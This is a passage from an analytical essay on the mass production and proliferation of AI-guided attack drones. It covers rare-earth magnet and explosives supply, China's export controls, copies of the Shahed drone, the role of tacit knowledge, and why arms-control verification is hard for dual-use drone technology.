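Explosives may be a tighter limit than magnets. Nine million drones carrying between half a kilogram and two kilograms of explosive each would need 4,500 to 18,000 tonnes, about 10 to 40 times the weight of their magnets.

Few governments publish how much military explosive they make, but artillery shells give a sense of scale. A standard American 155 mm shell holds roughly 7 to 11 kilograms of explosive, so the 9,000 tonnes would fill 800,000 to 1.3 million shells. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but delivered only about half of them on time. Shells also need steel cases and propellant, so explosives weren't the only cause of the delay, but the comparison suggests that making a million drones a month would strain explosives factories.

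The ingredients of explosives are common. TNT, for example, comes from toluene, which refineries get from oil, and nitric acid, which chemical plants make from ammonia. Mines and quarries use millions of tonnes of cheaper commercial explosives every year. The limit is the number of plants that can safely make the compact, powerful explosives used in weapons, and the United States closed its last TNT plant in the 1980s.

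Armies can get around a shortage of explosives for a while by using what they already have. Tollast describes soldiers fitting drones with warheads from anti-tank missiles and mines from old stocks. Explosives differ from magnets in that Russia, China and many NATO countries all make their own, so no single supplier could cut off its rivals, though a shortage would slow several armies at once.

### China's export controls

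China has restricted exports of many of these inputs since 2023. The table lists the main steps and their status in early December 2026.

| Start | What China restricted | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Some drones and drone parts, gallium, germanium and graphite | Licences still required |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
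| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, and magnets that contain them | Licences still required |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's measures of October 2025 were the most ambitious. They would have required a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to trade parts it had made itself, if those parts contained Chinese rare earths. China suspended them a month later, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), a summary by the law firm Clark Hill, lists six suspended announcements, some of which also covered battery materials.

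The suspension was due to end in November 2026. China extended it by two months while the two governments negotiated over trade, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Later in November it also extended the suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States. But the separate ban on exports to American military users remains, as Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The truce therefore helps American car makers more than makers of armed drones.

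China may have wanted its export controls on heavy rare earths to keep a scarce supply for its own factories as well as to put pressure on the United States. Sanderson notes that China depends on Myanmar for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, which help magnets withstand heat. A rebel army seized some of Myanmar's main mines in October 2024 and put a levy on exports, and by March 2025 shipments had fallen 89 percent from a year earlier. China announced the controls the following month and left out neodymium, which is much more plentiful.

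### What the controls did to exports

China exported 1,239 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, 74.3 percent less than a year earlier, according to S&P Global. Some car plants had to stop production. Exports recovered once officials began granting licences. *China Rare-Earth Exports to US, Japan Fell in December* puts the full-year total at 57,392 tonnes, just over 1 percent below the record 58,152 tonnes reported for 2024 in Adamas Intelligence's *Record rare earth magnet exports from China in 2024*.

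Even in May, China exported more than twice as much magnet material as nine million drones would need at 15 grams per motor, so a shortfall in total exports was always unlikely to stop drone production. Licences matter more because they let China decide who gets the magnets. Shipments to the United States fell by 20.3 percent in 2025, and the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* found a drop of 22 percent over the twelve months to April 2026.

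### Ukraine, Russia and the United States

Ukraine's drone makers have paid more and waited longer for parts, but they have kept increasing production. According to an analyst in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, the country made about 3,000 drones in early 2022 and imported nearly all of its complete systems from China. It now assembles 99 percent of its drones at home. Vyriy, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says 70 to 80 percent of its parts are Ukrainian, whereas three years ago nearly 90 percent were Chinese.

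Customs data seem to show the same change. ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026) reports that nearly 90 percent of Ukraine's imported drone parts came directly from China at the beginning of 2024, but only 28 percent did in the first eight months of 2026. But many of the parts that now arrive from Poland and the Czech Republic were very likely made in China. Parts counted as Ukrainian can also contain Chinese components, such as the magnets in a motor. The head of The Fourth Law told Defense Daily that 80 to 90 percent of "first-level" components, such as motors and cameras, were Ukrainian, but that the battery cells and camera sensors came from China.

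An executive at TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's larger drone makers, told ABC News that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut production by a similar proportion. A 60 percent cut to a plan of 7 million drones would leave 2.8 million. The European Union seems to accept that a full switch would be too costly, since CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine has secured an EU exemption to buy Chinese drone components.

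Russia also depends on Chinese parts but has had better access to them. Tollast reports that China shipped $14.5 million worth of complete drones directly to Russia in the first half of 2024, 72 times what Ukraine bought directly. Both sums are small because both armies mostly buy components and build the drones themselves. Russian companies that advertise domestic assembly have shown drones with Chinese brand names visible on the motors. Some Chinese companies have also restricted sales to Ukraine under pressure from their government, so the controls seem to restrict Ukraine more than Russia.

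US legal limits on Chinese parts will tighten in 2027, with new restrictions on critical minerals and chips taking effect in January and December, according to Defense Daily. Relaxing the rules would ease the shortage, but an army that relied on Chinese parts would risk losing its supply in a war with China, when it would need the most drones. An industry source told S&P Global in April 2026 that securing magnets would be the biggest challenge in expanding Western drone production over the next 6 to 12 months.

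### Western chips in Russian drones

The United States and the European Union have restricted exports of electronics to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Tollast reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has nevertheless identified an STMicroelectronics processor, the STM32F405, in the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. The same chip is common in the flight controllers of hobby drones.

This doesn't show that anyone smuggled the chip out of Europe. A Russian company could have bought a finished Chinese flight controller with the chip already on it, from a shop that sells to drone racers. STMicroelectronics has also expanded production in China, so a European brand name no longer shows where a chip was made or which government could have stopped the sale. In one American survey that Tollast cites, 44 percent of companies couldn't tell whether their own products contained chips from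 Chinese factories, so customs officers have little chance of finding out where chips end up.

China's controls seem to let some parts through for similar reasons, since parts reach Ukraine through Poland. A government can stop direct sales of a common part to an army, but it can't easily follow every part through a chain of resellers. It has more control over a specialised product with few buyers, such as a high-resolution thermal sensor.

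### Leverage is different from arms control

Governments can limit nuclear bombs by counting and guarding fissile material, but they can't track magnets closely enough to limit drones the same way. Metalnomist's and MarketPublishers' estimates of world magnet output in 2025 differ by 5,000 tonnes, more than nine times what nine million drones would need even at 15 grams per motor. Trade statistics also miss the magnets inside finished products, as the Center on Global Energy Policy points out. An inspector therefore couldn't detect a secret drone factory by comparing magnet production with magnet sales.

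China can use its position as a supplier to make drones scarcer or more expensive for one country while it continues to supply another and build its own. If it cut off Ukraine, Russia would have less reason to hold back. China is also one of the states that would have to be restrained, so its control over supply could limit everyone only if it accepted the same limit.

Restricting rare earth exports also encourages other countries to depend less on China. After China restricted them in 2010, Japan cut its demand for rare earths by 30 percent, according to the IEA. The Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* describes a July 2025 deal in which the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials and buy 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year from it. Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials’ Project Swarm pools U.S. drone and robotics demand* reports that the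 company plans capacity of 10,000 tonnes a year and will let drone makers reserve enough magnets for about two million drones. At 50 grams each, those drones would use 100 tonnes, or 1 percent of the planned annual capacity.

Replacing China's supply across the whole economy will take much longer. The IEA estimates that meeting the demand for magnet rare earths outside China, which comes mostly from uses such as cars, would cost about $60 billion over ten years. An army doesn't have to wait for that. The magnets for a million drones weigh about 50 tonnes and would cost $2.2 million at the average price, or $22 million at ten times that price, so a government could store several years' supply in one warehouse. A stockpile would weaken China's leverage over magnets, but the government would have to guess which motors it will need, and it would still need sensors and battery cells, which are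 harder to replace or store.

This gives rival states a reason to build factories and stockpiles before a war, and each may see the other's preparations as a threat. China's controls may slow American drone production for a few years, but they are also helping to create a second supply of magnets that China can't shut off.

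## How freely available is the knowledge to build them?

Most of the engineering behind a drone that follows a target is public, and a small team can learn it from free code, published papers and hobby forums. Governments can't take back software that people have already downloaded, though they can still withhold materials, as China can by refusing to sell magnets to a rival. It is much less certain that a small team could build a reliable weapon and keep it working once the enemy adapts.

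### What anyone can look up

Hobbyists began writing ArduPilot, a free program for flying drones, in the late 2000s. It keeps an aircraft level, holds its height and steers it from one point on a map to the next. Anyone may read, copy and change the code. Its developers mostly had surveying, rescue work and recreation in mind, but they can't check who downloads it. In June 2025 Ukraine used ArduPilot on drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at their bases.

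Research on computer vision is just as open. In June 2015, a month before the open letter on AI weapons, Joseph Redmon and colleagues released YOLO, a neural network that finds and labels objects in live video. Redmon later gave up this research, partly because of its military uses, but others kept improving the method. Researchers also publish software that follows a marked object from frame to frame, and they compare methods on shared test videos, so a newcomer can see which work best. Camera drones that follow a cyclist or a skier have been on sale since about 2016. Following a truck is much the same problem, so civilian and military versions of this software are very hard to tell apart.

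Armies and arms companies keep some things secret, such as the details of warheads, fuses and jam-resistant radios. A team also has to make its software work on a drone that shakes, overheats and loses its picture, and research papers rarely explain how to fix those faults.

### The Shahed and its copies

The Shahed-136 is the best-documented example of a cheap attack drone that states have copied. Russia began using Iranian-made ones against Ukraine in September 2022, under the name Geran-2, and then arranged to build its own.

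Russia paid Iran to teach it how to build the Shahed-136. According to TWZ's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?*, Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone, and the two sides settled on $193,000 each for an order of 6,000. The whole contract came to $1.75 billion, including equipment, software and technology transfer. The drones alone would have cost about $1.16 billion. These figures come from a website called Iran Cyber News and call for some caution. If they are right, Russia paid around $590 million, roughly a third of the total, for help and equipment even though it already had finished drones to take apart.

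The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, studied other leaked documents from the factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, and found them coherent. Work was due to start in January 2023 with extensive Iranian help. Alabuga would first assemble 100 drones a month from Iranian kits, then make its own airframes, and finally build another 4,000 drones by September 2025 with little help from Iran, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). The factory sent its first specialists to Iran for training in March 2023. About a quarter of the kits arrived damaged. The Washington Post, which obtained the documents, found delays and a heavy reliance on foreign electronics, but also steady progress.

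By August 2025 the factory was making more than 5,500 drones a month almost without Iranian help, according to NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise* (2025). That was more than the plan had allowed for its entire last phase. Iran was uneasy about losing control of the design, which Russia had by then changed considerably. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Major Developments at Alabuga SEZ Point to Significant Expansion* lists improvements to the range, airframe, payload and ability to evade air defences. A year later Russia was making about 3,000 of the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 a month, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026).

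Making the drone in Russia may have saved less than the dollar figures suggest. The planners expected a Russian-built Shahed to cost $48,800, 75 percent below the $193,000 import price. But Militarnyi's *The cost of Shahed-136 for Russia has been reported* also gives the prices in roubles, and these fell by only 63 percent, from 12 million to 4.4 million. The dollar figures exaggerate the drop because they convert the first price at about 62 roubles to the dollar and the second at 90. The factory also planned to charge its customer 14.9 million roubles per drone, more than the import price, probably to pay for the production lines. The often-quoted later price of $70,000 comes from a Ukrainian intelligence source who spoke to CNN, according to UNN's *Russia wants to produce over 6,000 "Shaheds" per month*.

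The United States copied Iran's Shahed drone from a captured one. "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America," said Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, as reported by The EurAsian Times (2026). According to Sandboxx, the Arizona company SpektreWorks first made its copy as a practice target for American air defences, and developing and testing the weapon took about 12 months. SOAA's *The Rise of America's LUCAS Drone* gives 18 months from concept to development, perhaps counting from an earlier start.

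The first American unit with LUCAS drones was in the Middle East by December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025) called the deployment a tacit recognition that American industry had fallen behind in cheap weapons. The unit first fired LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran.

| Version | Key date | Price each | Main changes |
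|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136, sold to Russia | in use against Ukraine from September 2022 | $193,000, agreed for 6,000 | original design |
| Geran-2, made in Russia | almost independent of Iran by August 2025 | about $70,000, outside estimate | more range and payload, harder to intercept |
| Geran-4 and Geran-5 | about 3,000 a month by August 2026 | no reliable figure | jet engine |
| LUCAS | first combat in February 2026 | $35,000, reported unit price | smaller, with a lighter warhead |

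The American copy looks cheapest partly because it is smaller. It may also be the most automated, but the evidence is thin. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) calls it "largely autonomous", and DroneXL (2026) says it has AI flight controls and swarm coordination, though neither description shows how it finds a target.

A one-way attack drone is hard to keep secret because some always crash without exploding, and the enemy can then study them. Russia and the United States both copied the Shahed quickly, but they have large aircraft industries, so their success doesn't show that a country without one could have done it as fast.

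### What a design leaves out

The best-known argument that designs are not enough comes from two sociologists at Edinburgh. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a nuclear bomb depends on physics and also on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to explain, such as how to ride a bicycle. If one generation of designers retired without training the next, their successors would have to reinvent part of the bomb.

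The history of the first atomic bomb supports them. Physicists expected that producing the nuclear material would be hard and that building the bomb itself would be easy. According to the version of the study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

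Copying the atomic bomb was no quicker than inventing it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to build the same bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain took five, although more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years. An American official remarked that having a detailed design doesn't mean you can build the weapon on the first try.

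MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. Another thought that a new recruit, even one who knew the right physics, needed five years to become useful.

The timings are weaker evidence than they look, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce their own plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, and also that later programmes could buy equipment that the first had to invent, recruit people from civilian industry and start out knowing that a bomb was possible. Dennis's article in a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

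Dennis adds that skills can be built into machines. Copying DNA once took a technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine for it. Similarly, drone flight controllers now make adjustments that hobbyists used to make by feel. He also points out that the American physicists of the 1930s had often learned electronics from amateur radio. Drone racing has given today's engineers, including the founders of Neros, similar training.

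Drones differ most from nuclear weapons in how much a failed test costs. If a fault appears in one launch out of 20, an army that makes 59 launches has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. Those launches would cost about $30,000 with $500 drones and about $240 million with Patriot missiles at $4.05 million each. No state could test nuclear bombs that way. Drone builders still need tacit knowledge, but they can acquire it in weeks if they have somewhere to fly and someone trying to jam their drones.

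Russia's experience with the Shahed fits this. Russia paid Iran heavily for training and kits, and within about two and a half years it no longer needed Iran's help.

### The Gillis' prediction

The security scholars Andrea and Mauro Gilli made a similar argument about drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argued that a state needs laboratories, test sites and experience that it can't easily borrow from other industries, and that its armed forces need the organisation and infrastructure to use drones well. They looked at loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled with them.

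They took their clearest examples from large aircraft. In The Diplomat (2016), they wrote that one high-end American drone such as the Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground and satellites that cost billions of dollars. They concluded that the use of drone strikes "will not proliferate". In a second article for The Diplomat (2016), they likened counting a country's drones to counting its trains and ignoring the length of its railways.

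Several of their judgements now look wrong. They noted that Turkey had failed to build its own version of the Predator, an older American drone, and was trying to buy the Reaper. Within a few years, Turkey was exporting armed drones to much of the world. They doubted Iran's drones because the country had a history of showing off fake weapons, but the United States has since copied an Iranian drone. They also thought that drone wars between states were not viable in the near future. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones at Ukraine in a single week of November 2026.

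The Gillis' main mistake was to judge all drones by the Reaper. An FPV drone needs only a small crew and no satellite. The Gillis knew that cheap drones existed, but expected gunfire and jamming to make them useless. They were right that such drones are easy to stop, but didn't foresee armies buying so many that losing most of them would be acceptable.

Their point about organisation has held up better. The United States had the money and the engineers for Replicator and still delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Its late FPV deliveries are weaker evidence, because the companies were short of parts, not know-how. Ukraine has built pilot schools, a procurement agency and software for recording hits, and a country that copied only its drones would have none of these. A later paper by the Gillis and three co-authors, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and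 colleagues, 2022), treats drones as the latest stage in a long contest between aircraft trying to hide and defenders trying to find them, in which skill still matters a great deal.

Ukraine's approvals of new weapons show how widely design knowledge has spread inside one country. Its defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment for purchase in the first eight months of 2026, and Ukrainian companies made nearly 91 percent of them, according to UA.News. The total includes weapons and equipment other than drones. Some models may be small variations on others, and approval doesn't mean that the army bought many of them.

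Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few advanced firms can design modern weapons. It fits the Gillis' argument about organisation, because a ministry must be able to test and approve new models at that speed. It may also mean that designs go out of date quickly.

Some of this knowledge is now reaching richer countries. On 1 July 2026 Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones, for delivery to the U.S. Army. The Pentagon has also ordered 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian company, F-Drones.

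### Is battlefield data the scarce input?

Developers can train a neural network on public collections of pictures, but these mostly show clean vehicles in good light. A drone's camera over the front records blurred shapes under netting, half hidden by smoke, which may be unlike anything in those collections. So developers need pictures from real attacks, and someone has to label what is in each one.

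Ukraine has these pictures and has begun to share them. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its defence minister, said that "partners want our data", according to UNITED24 Media. The same month, Brave1, a Ukrainian state body that supports defence companies, opened a secure "Dataroom" where developers can train and test AI models, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that on 12 March Fedorov announced Ukraine would also open its data to allies' AI models.

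Ukraine's government says the exchange benefits both sides because foreign companies get real combat data and Ukraine gets better systems sooner (Euromaidan Press, *AI data for autonomous drone development*, 2026). Only eligible allies can take part, and the models are for semi-autonomous weapons (Euromaidan Press, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). Steckler and Winter-Levy see the data as a source of leverage for a country that depends on its allies for much else (*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, 2026).

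The collection contains millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). At 30 frames a second, a million frames is only about nine hours of video. The collection's value probably lies more in the variety of flights and the labeling, which takes people a long time, than in the amount of video.

Old data also lose value as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. In an earlier invented example, guidance raised the hit rate from 20 to 45 percent. Suppose two armies start with the same data, and each army's hit rate then falls by two percentage points a week until it updates its software. An army that updates every four weeks averages 41 percent, while one that updates every 12 weeks averages 33 percent and has guidance barely better than none just before each update.

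CEPA says the innovation cycle at the front lasts months, or sometimes weeks. To keep up, an army has to get video back from its units, label it, retrain the software, test it and send it out again. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" scheme lets foreign companies take part in some of this process by trying their products in near-combat conditions and hearing from soldiers who use them. A state that stole Ukraine's whole collection of footage would get a good start but would lack any footage gathered after the theft.

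Training data matter much less when a pilot marks the target, because published methods can track a Russian truck without having been trained on images of one. The shortage of training data therefore affects weapons that find their own targets more than weapons that finish an attack a person has begun.

Ukraine can't control the supply of combat data as tightly as China controls magnets. Russia also has a large collection, and other armies can partly make up for a lack of it with exercises and computer-generated images. But Chinese researchers have complained of a lack of varied, real-world data, and no exercise reproduces an enemy who is trying to survive. Recent combat experience is probably harder for great powers at peace to get than any design.

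### Armed groups, cartels and smaller states

The letter's signatories expected AI weapons to reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. Armed drones have spread to such groups, but mostly by other routes, and there is little evidence that many of these drones were AI-guided.

| User | What it has used | Main source | Public evidence of AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2016–17 | small drones that drop grenades | shops and home workshops | none |
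| Mexican cartels, since about 2020 | bomb-dropping drones, later FPV drones | shops and workshops | none confirmed |
| Houthis in Yemen | long-range attack drones | Iran | little; many steer by satellite navigation |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | armed drones and loitering munitions | Turkey and Israel | crews played a part in attacks; details unclear |
| Libya's UN-recognised government, 2020 | Kargu-2 | Turkey | disputed |

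Islamic State and the cartels bought civilian drones and adapted them. The Houthis had a state's backing, and Azerbaijan bought its drones as an ordinary customer. None of these routes requires a great power's mass-produced drones to reach the black market, so closing the large factories would achieve less than the signatories hoped.

Armed groups evidently find drones useful, although the Gillis argued in 2016 that they had little use for them because mortars and car bombs gave better value. But the Gillis were right that owning a drone doesn't guarantee using it well. For example, Iraq's air force killed some of Iraq's own soldiers in its first drone strike.

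AI guidance may be so rare in these cases because a cartel attacking a village or a rival gang rarely meets jamming, so its pilots have little need of terminal guidance. That would change if police forces bought more jammers. The evidence could also be incomplete, because few investigators examine the wreckage of small drones, and those who do can't tell what software a burnt processor ran.

Price is unlikely to hold armed groups back for long, because the necessary computers are cheap. The UN human rights office warned in 2026 that autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them, according to Anews. The office was making a forecast and didn't identify any group that had such a weapon.

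### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim that Kargu-2 drones chose their own targets in Libya rests on a few sentences in a long report by the UN panel monitoring the country's arms embargo. The panel wrote that combat drones or autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down and "remotely engaged" retreating forces.

At least three events would fit both this description and the panel's remark that the weapons could attack without a data link. An operator might have marked a vehicle before the link failed, in which case the drone was using terminal guidance. The drone might have flown to coordinates entered before launch. Or it might have searched the area and chosen a target by itself, as most of the headlines assumed. It would have acted as an autonomous weapon only in this last case.

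The words "remotely engaged" suggest that people took part, but they may refer to the other drones in the same sentence. The manufacturer's statement that an operator must order each attack isn't conclusive either, since the company had an obvious interest in saying so and may have been describing how customers were supposed to use the drone. Investigators would need the settings of a particular drone and a record of what its operator did to settle the matter, and neither is public.

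Libya is a clearer case of spread. The Kargu-2 reached one side of the civil war there through the Turkish government, despite a UN embargo in force since 2011.

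## Do cheap materials and open knowledge make a race harder to restrain?

Cheap materials and open knowledge make a race harder to restrain mainly because they make cheating easier to hide. A government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have given it up too. Nuclear inspectors can partly confirm this because bombs need a rare material that only a few plants produce. AI-guided weapons need no such material, so inspectors would have to examine factories, software or the attacks themselves.

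### How nuclear inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Each state declares how much material it has and where it is. Inspectors weigh the material, take samples and measure its radiation, then seal the containers and leave cameras running. On the next visit they check whether the totals still match.

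Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that monitoring the plants that make fissile material works better than looking for finished bombs, because the plants are usually large, few in number and slow to produce it. Once a state has the material, making a weapon is a small job that it can do quickly at a military base and pass off as a test of ordinary explosives.

Even so, the accounting is imprecise. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its books could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for 10 bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

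With AI-guided drones, a gap of 1 percent would mean far more weapons but much less destruction. A state that made nine million drones a year and hid 1 percent would have 90,000. That is plenty for a surprise attack, since Ukraine says it used 117 against Russian bombers in June 2025. The hidden drones would matter much less in a long war, because an army that used nine million a year would use 90,000 in about four days.

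Inspectors couldn't find the missing drones by tracking magnets, because estimates of world magnet output are far too rough. The other steps of a nuclear inspection wouldn't work for drones either.

| What nuclear inspectors do | Why it fails for AI-guided drones |
|---|---|
| Count a material that every bomb needs | The materials also go into cars, phones and toys |
| Watch a few large plants | Small workshops can assemble drones, and the factories look civilian |
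| Measure whether the material is suitable for a weapon | The same camera and processor can follow a cyclist or a truck |
| Return later to check that nothing has changed | An army can load new software minutes after the inspectors leave |

The most serious problem may be that software is easy to change. An engineer could delete the step that makes a drone wait for its pilot's approval.

### Why arms control is rare

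States rarely limit their weapons, partly because they fear their rivals will cheat. A state could prove its honesty by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the inspectors would see too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal has to allow enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming.

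Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that tries to detect it. If we leave out the discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps the deal when

[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most that a cheat can lose if the deal collapses. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught, and *k* is the cost of arming. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

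The table shows how high *t* has to be, using invented numbers and keeping *S* at 10.

| Case | λ | k | G | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 2 | 40 | 50% |
| Arming is cheaper | 0.20 | 1 | 40 | 63% |
| Arming is quicker | 0.25 | 2 | 40 | 73% |
| Hidden weapons matter less | 0.20 | 2 | 30 | 25% |
| All three changes | 0.25 | 1 | 30 | 53% |

Weapons that are cheap and quick to build need closer monitoring, but that need could be largely offset if a hidden stock of them matters less than a hidden nuclear bomb would. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a hidden bomb matters less under the limit. A cap on drones might similarly survive some cheating that would ruin a ban.

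The model probably overstates the prospects for restraint in AI-guided weapons, for two reasons. Cheap weapons make *S* smaller, because a deal to avoid building them saves less money. The model also assumes that a state reveals its new weapons as soon as it has them, to get a better bargain, but an army whose drones no longer needed human approval to attack might prefer to keep that secret until a war began.

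Iraq's history gives some support to the idea that states fear inspectors. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, so in principle it could have proved this and avoided the American invasion of 2003. But to prove it, Iraq would have had to let inspectors into Saddam Hussein's palaces, where he lived, because they were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors would also have needed access to the security office that guarded him, because it was also responsible for concealing the programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide.

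Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could watch a ship being built over several years. They couldn't agree to limit aircraft, since a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have been able to tell which a factory was building, but Britain worried that they would also discover how low its military stocks were.

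Governments sometimes find a way around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave inspectors narrower access, and a sensor at one factory could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. So states may exaggerate the danger of inspections, and can change their minds after examining that danger more closely.

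Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar technical fix for two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, only one of which was illegal under the treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. However, no measurement from outside a drone would show whether its software waits for a person's approval.

### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the severity of this problem depends on a technology's distinguishability and integration. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and they learn more about other things when the technology has many uses. An inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones might also learn how much the country could produce in a war, or pick up trade secrets.

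They score distinguishability by whether the military version looks different from the civilian one, whether engineers develop it differently, whether armies deploy it in a recognisable way and how long it takes to convert one into the other. They score integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy, based on how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply people can adopt it.

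They then applied this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Easy to tell from civilian versions | Hard to tell from civilian versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles: 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Cheating is hard to detect: 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology |
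| **Many uses** | Inspections reveal secrets: 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft | Both problems at once, the "dead zone": 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones since 2006 |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. States accept inspections anyway, according to Vaynman and Volpe, because inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it didn't mention any wider military risk.

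They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The same researchers scored both the technologies and the outcomes, which weakens this evidence, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. One of those is biotechnology, where states did agree on a ban but without a way to verify it. Another is motor vehicles, where states may have reached no agreement only because nobody wanted one.

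Technologies that changed category are better evidence, because the same rivals negotiated before and after the change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles, unlike space rockets, sat in underground silos, and the two governments then agreed on limits without inspections.

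Space technology, by contrast, became harder to restrain as spacecraft gained more uses. Early satellites had narrow purposes that intelligence agencies could identify, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused, and three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed.

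Vaynman co-wrote both studies, but they explain the missile agreement differently. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* credits better satellites, while *Dual Use Deception* argues that the rockets had become easier to tell apart, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that focused on their physical differences. If better satellites made the agreement possible, better sensors might one day help with drones too, but if the change in the rockets did, states would probably have to build or deploy armed drones in ways that make them recognisable.

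Vaynman argues in her later book that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### How the theory applies to drones and AI

In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate military drones as easy to distinguish from civilian ones until 2006, because almost no civilian drones existed before then. That year the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Since then, civilian and military drones have often used the same parts and done similar jobs, and people can convert one into the other with few changes. States have considered new limits on drones but agreed on none, and by 2012 the main export agreement covered only 7 percent of the systems on the market.

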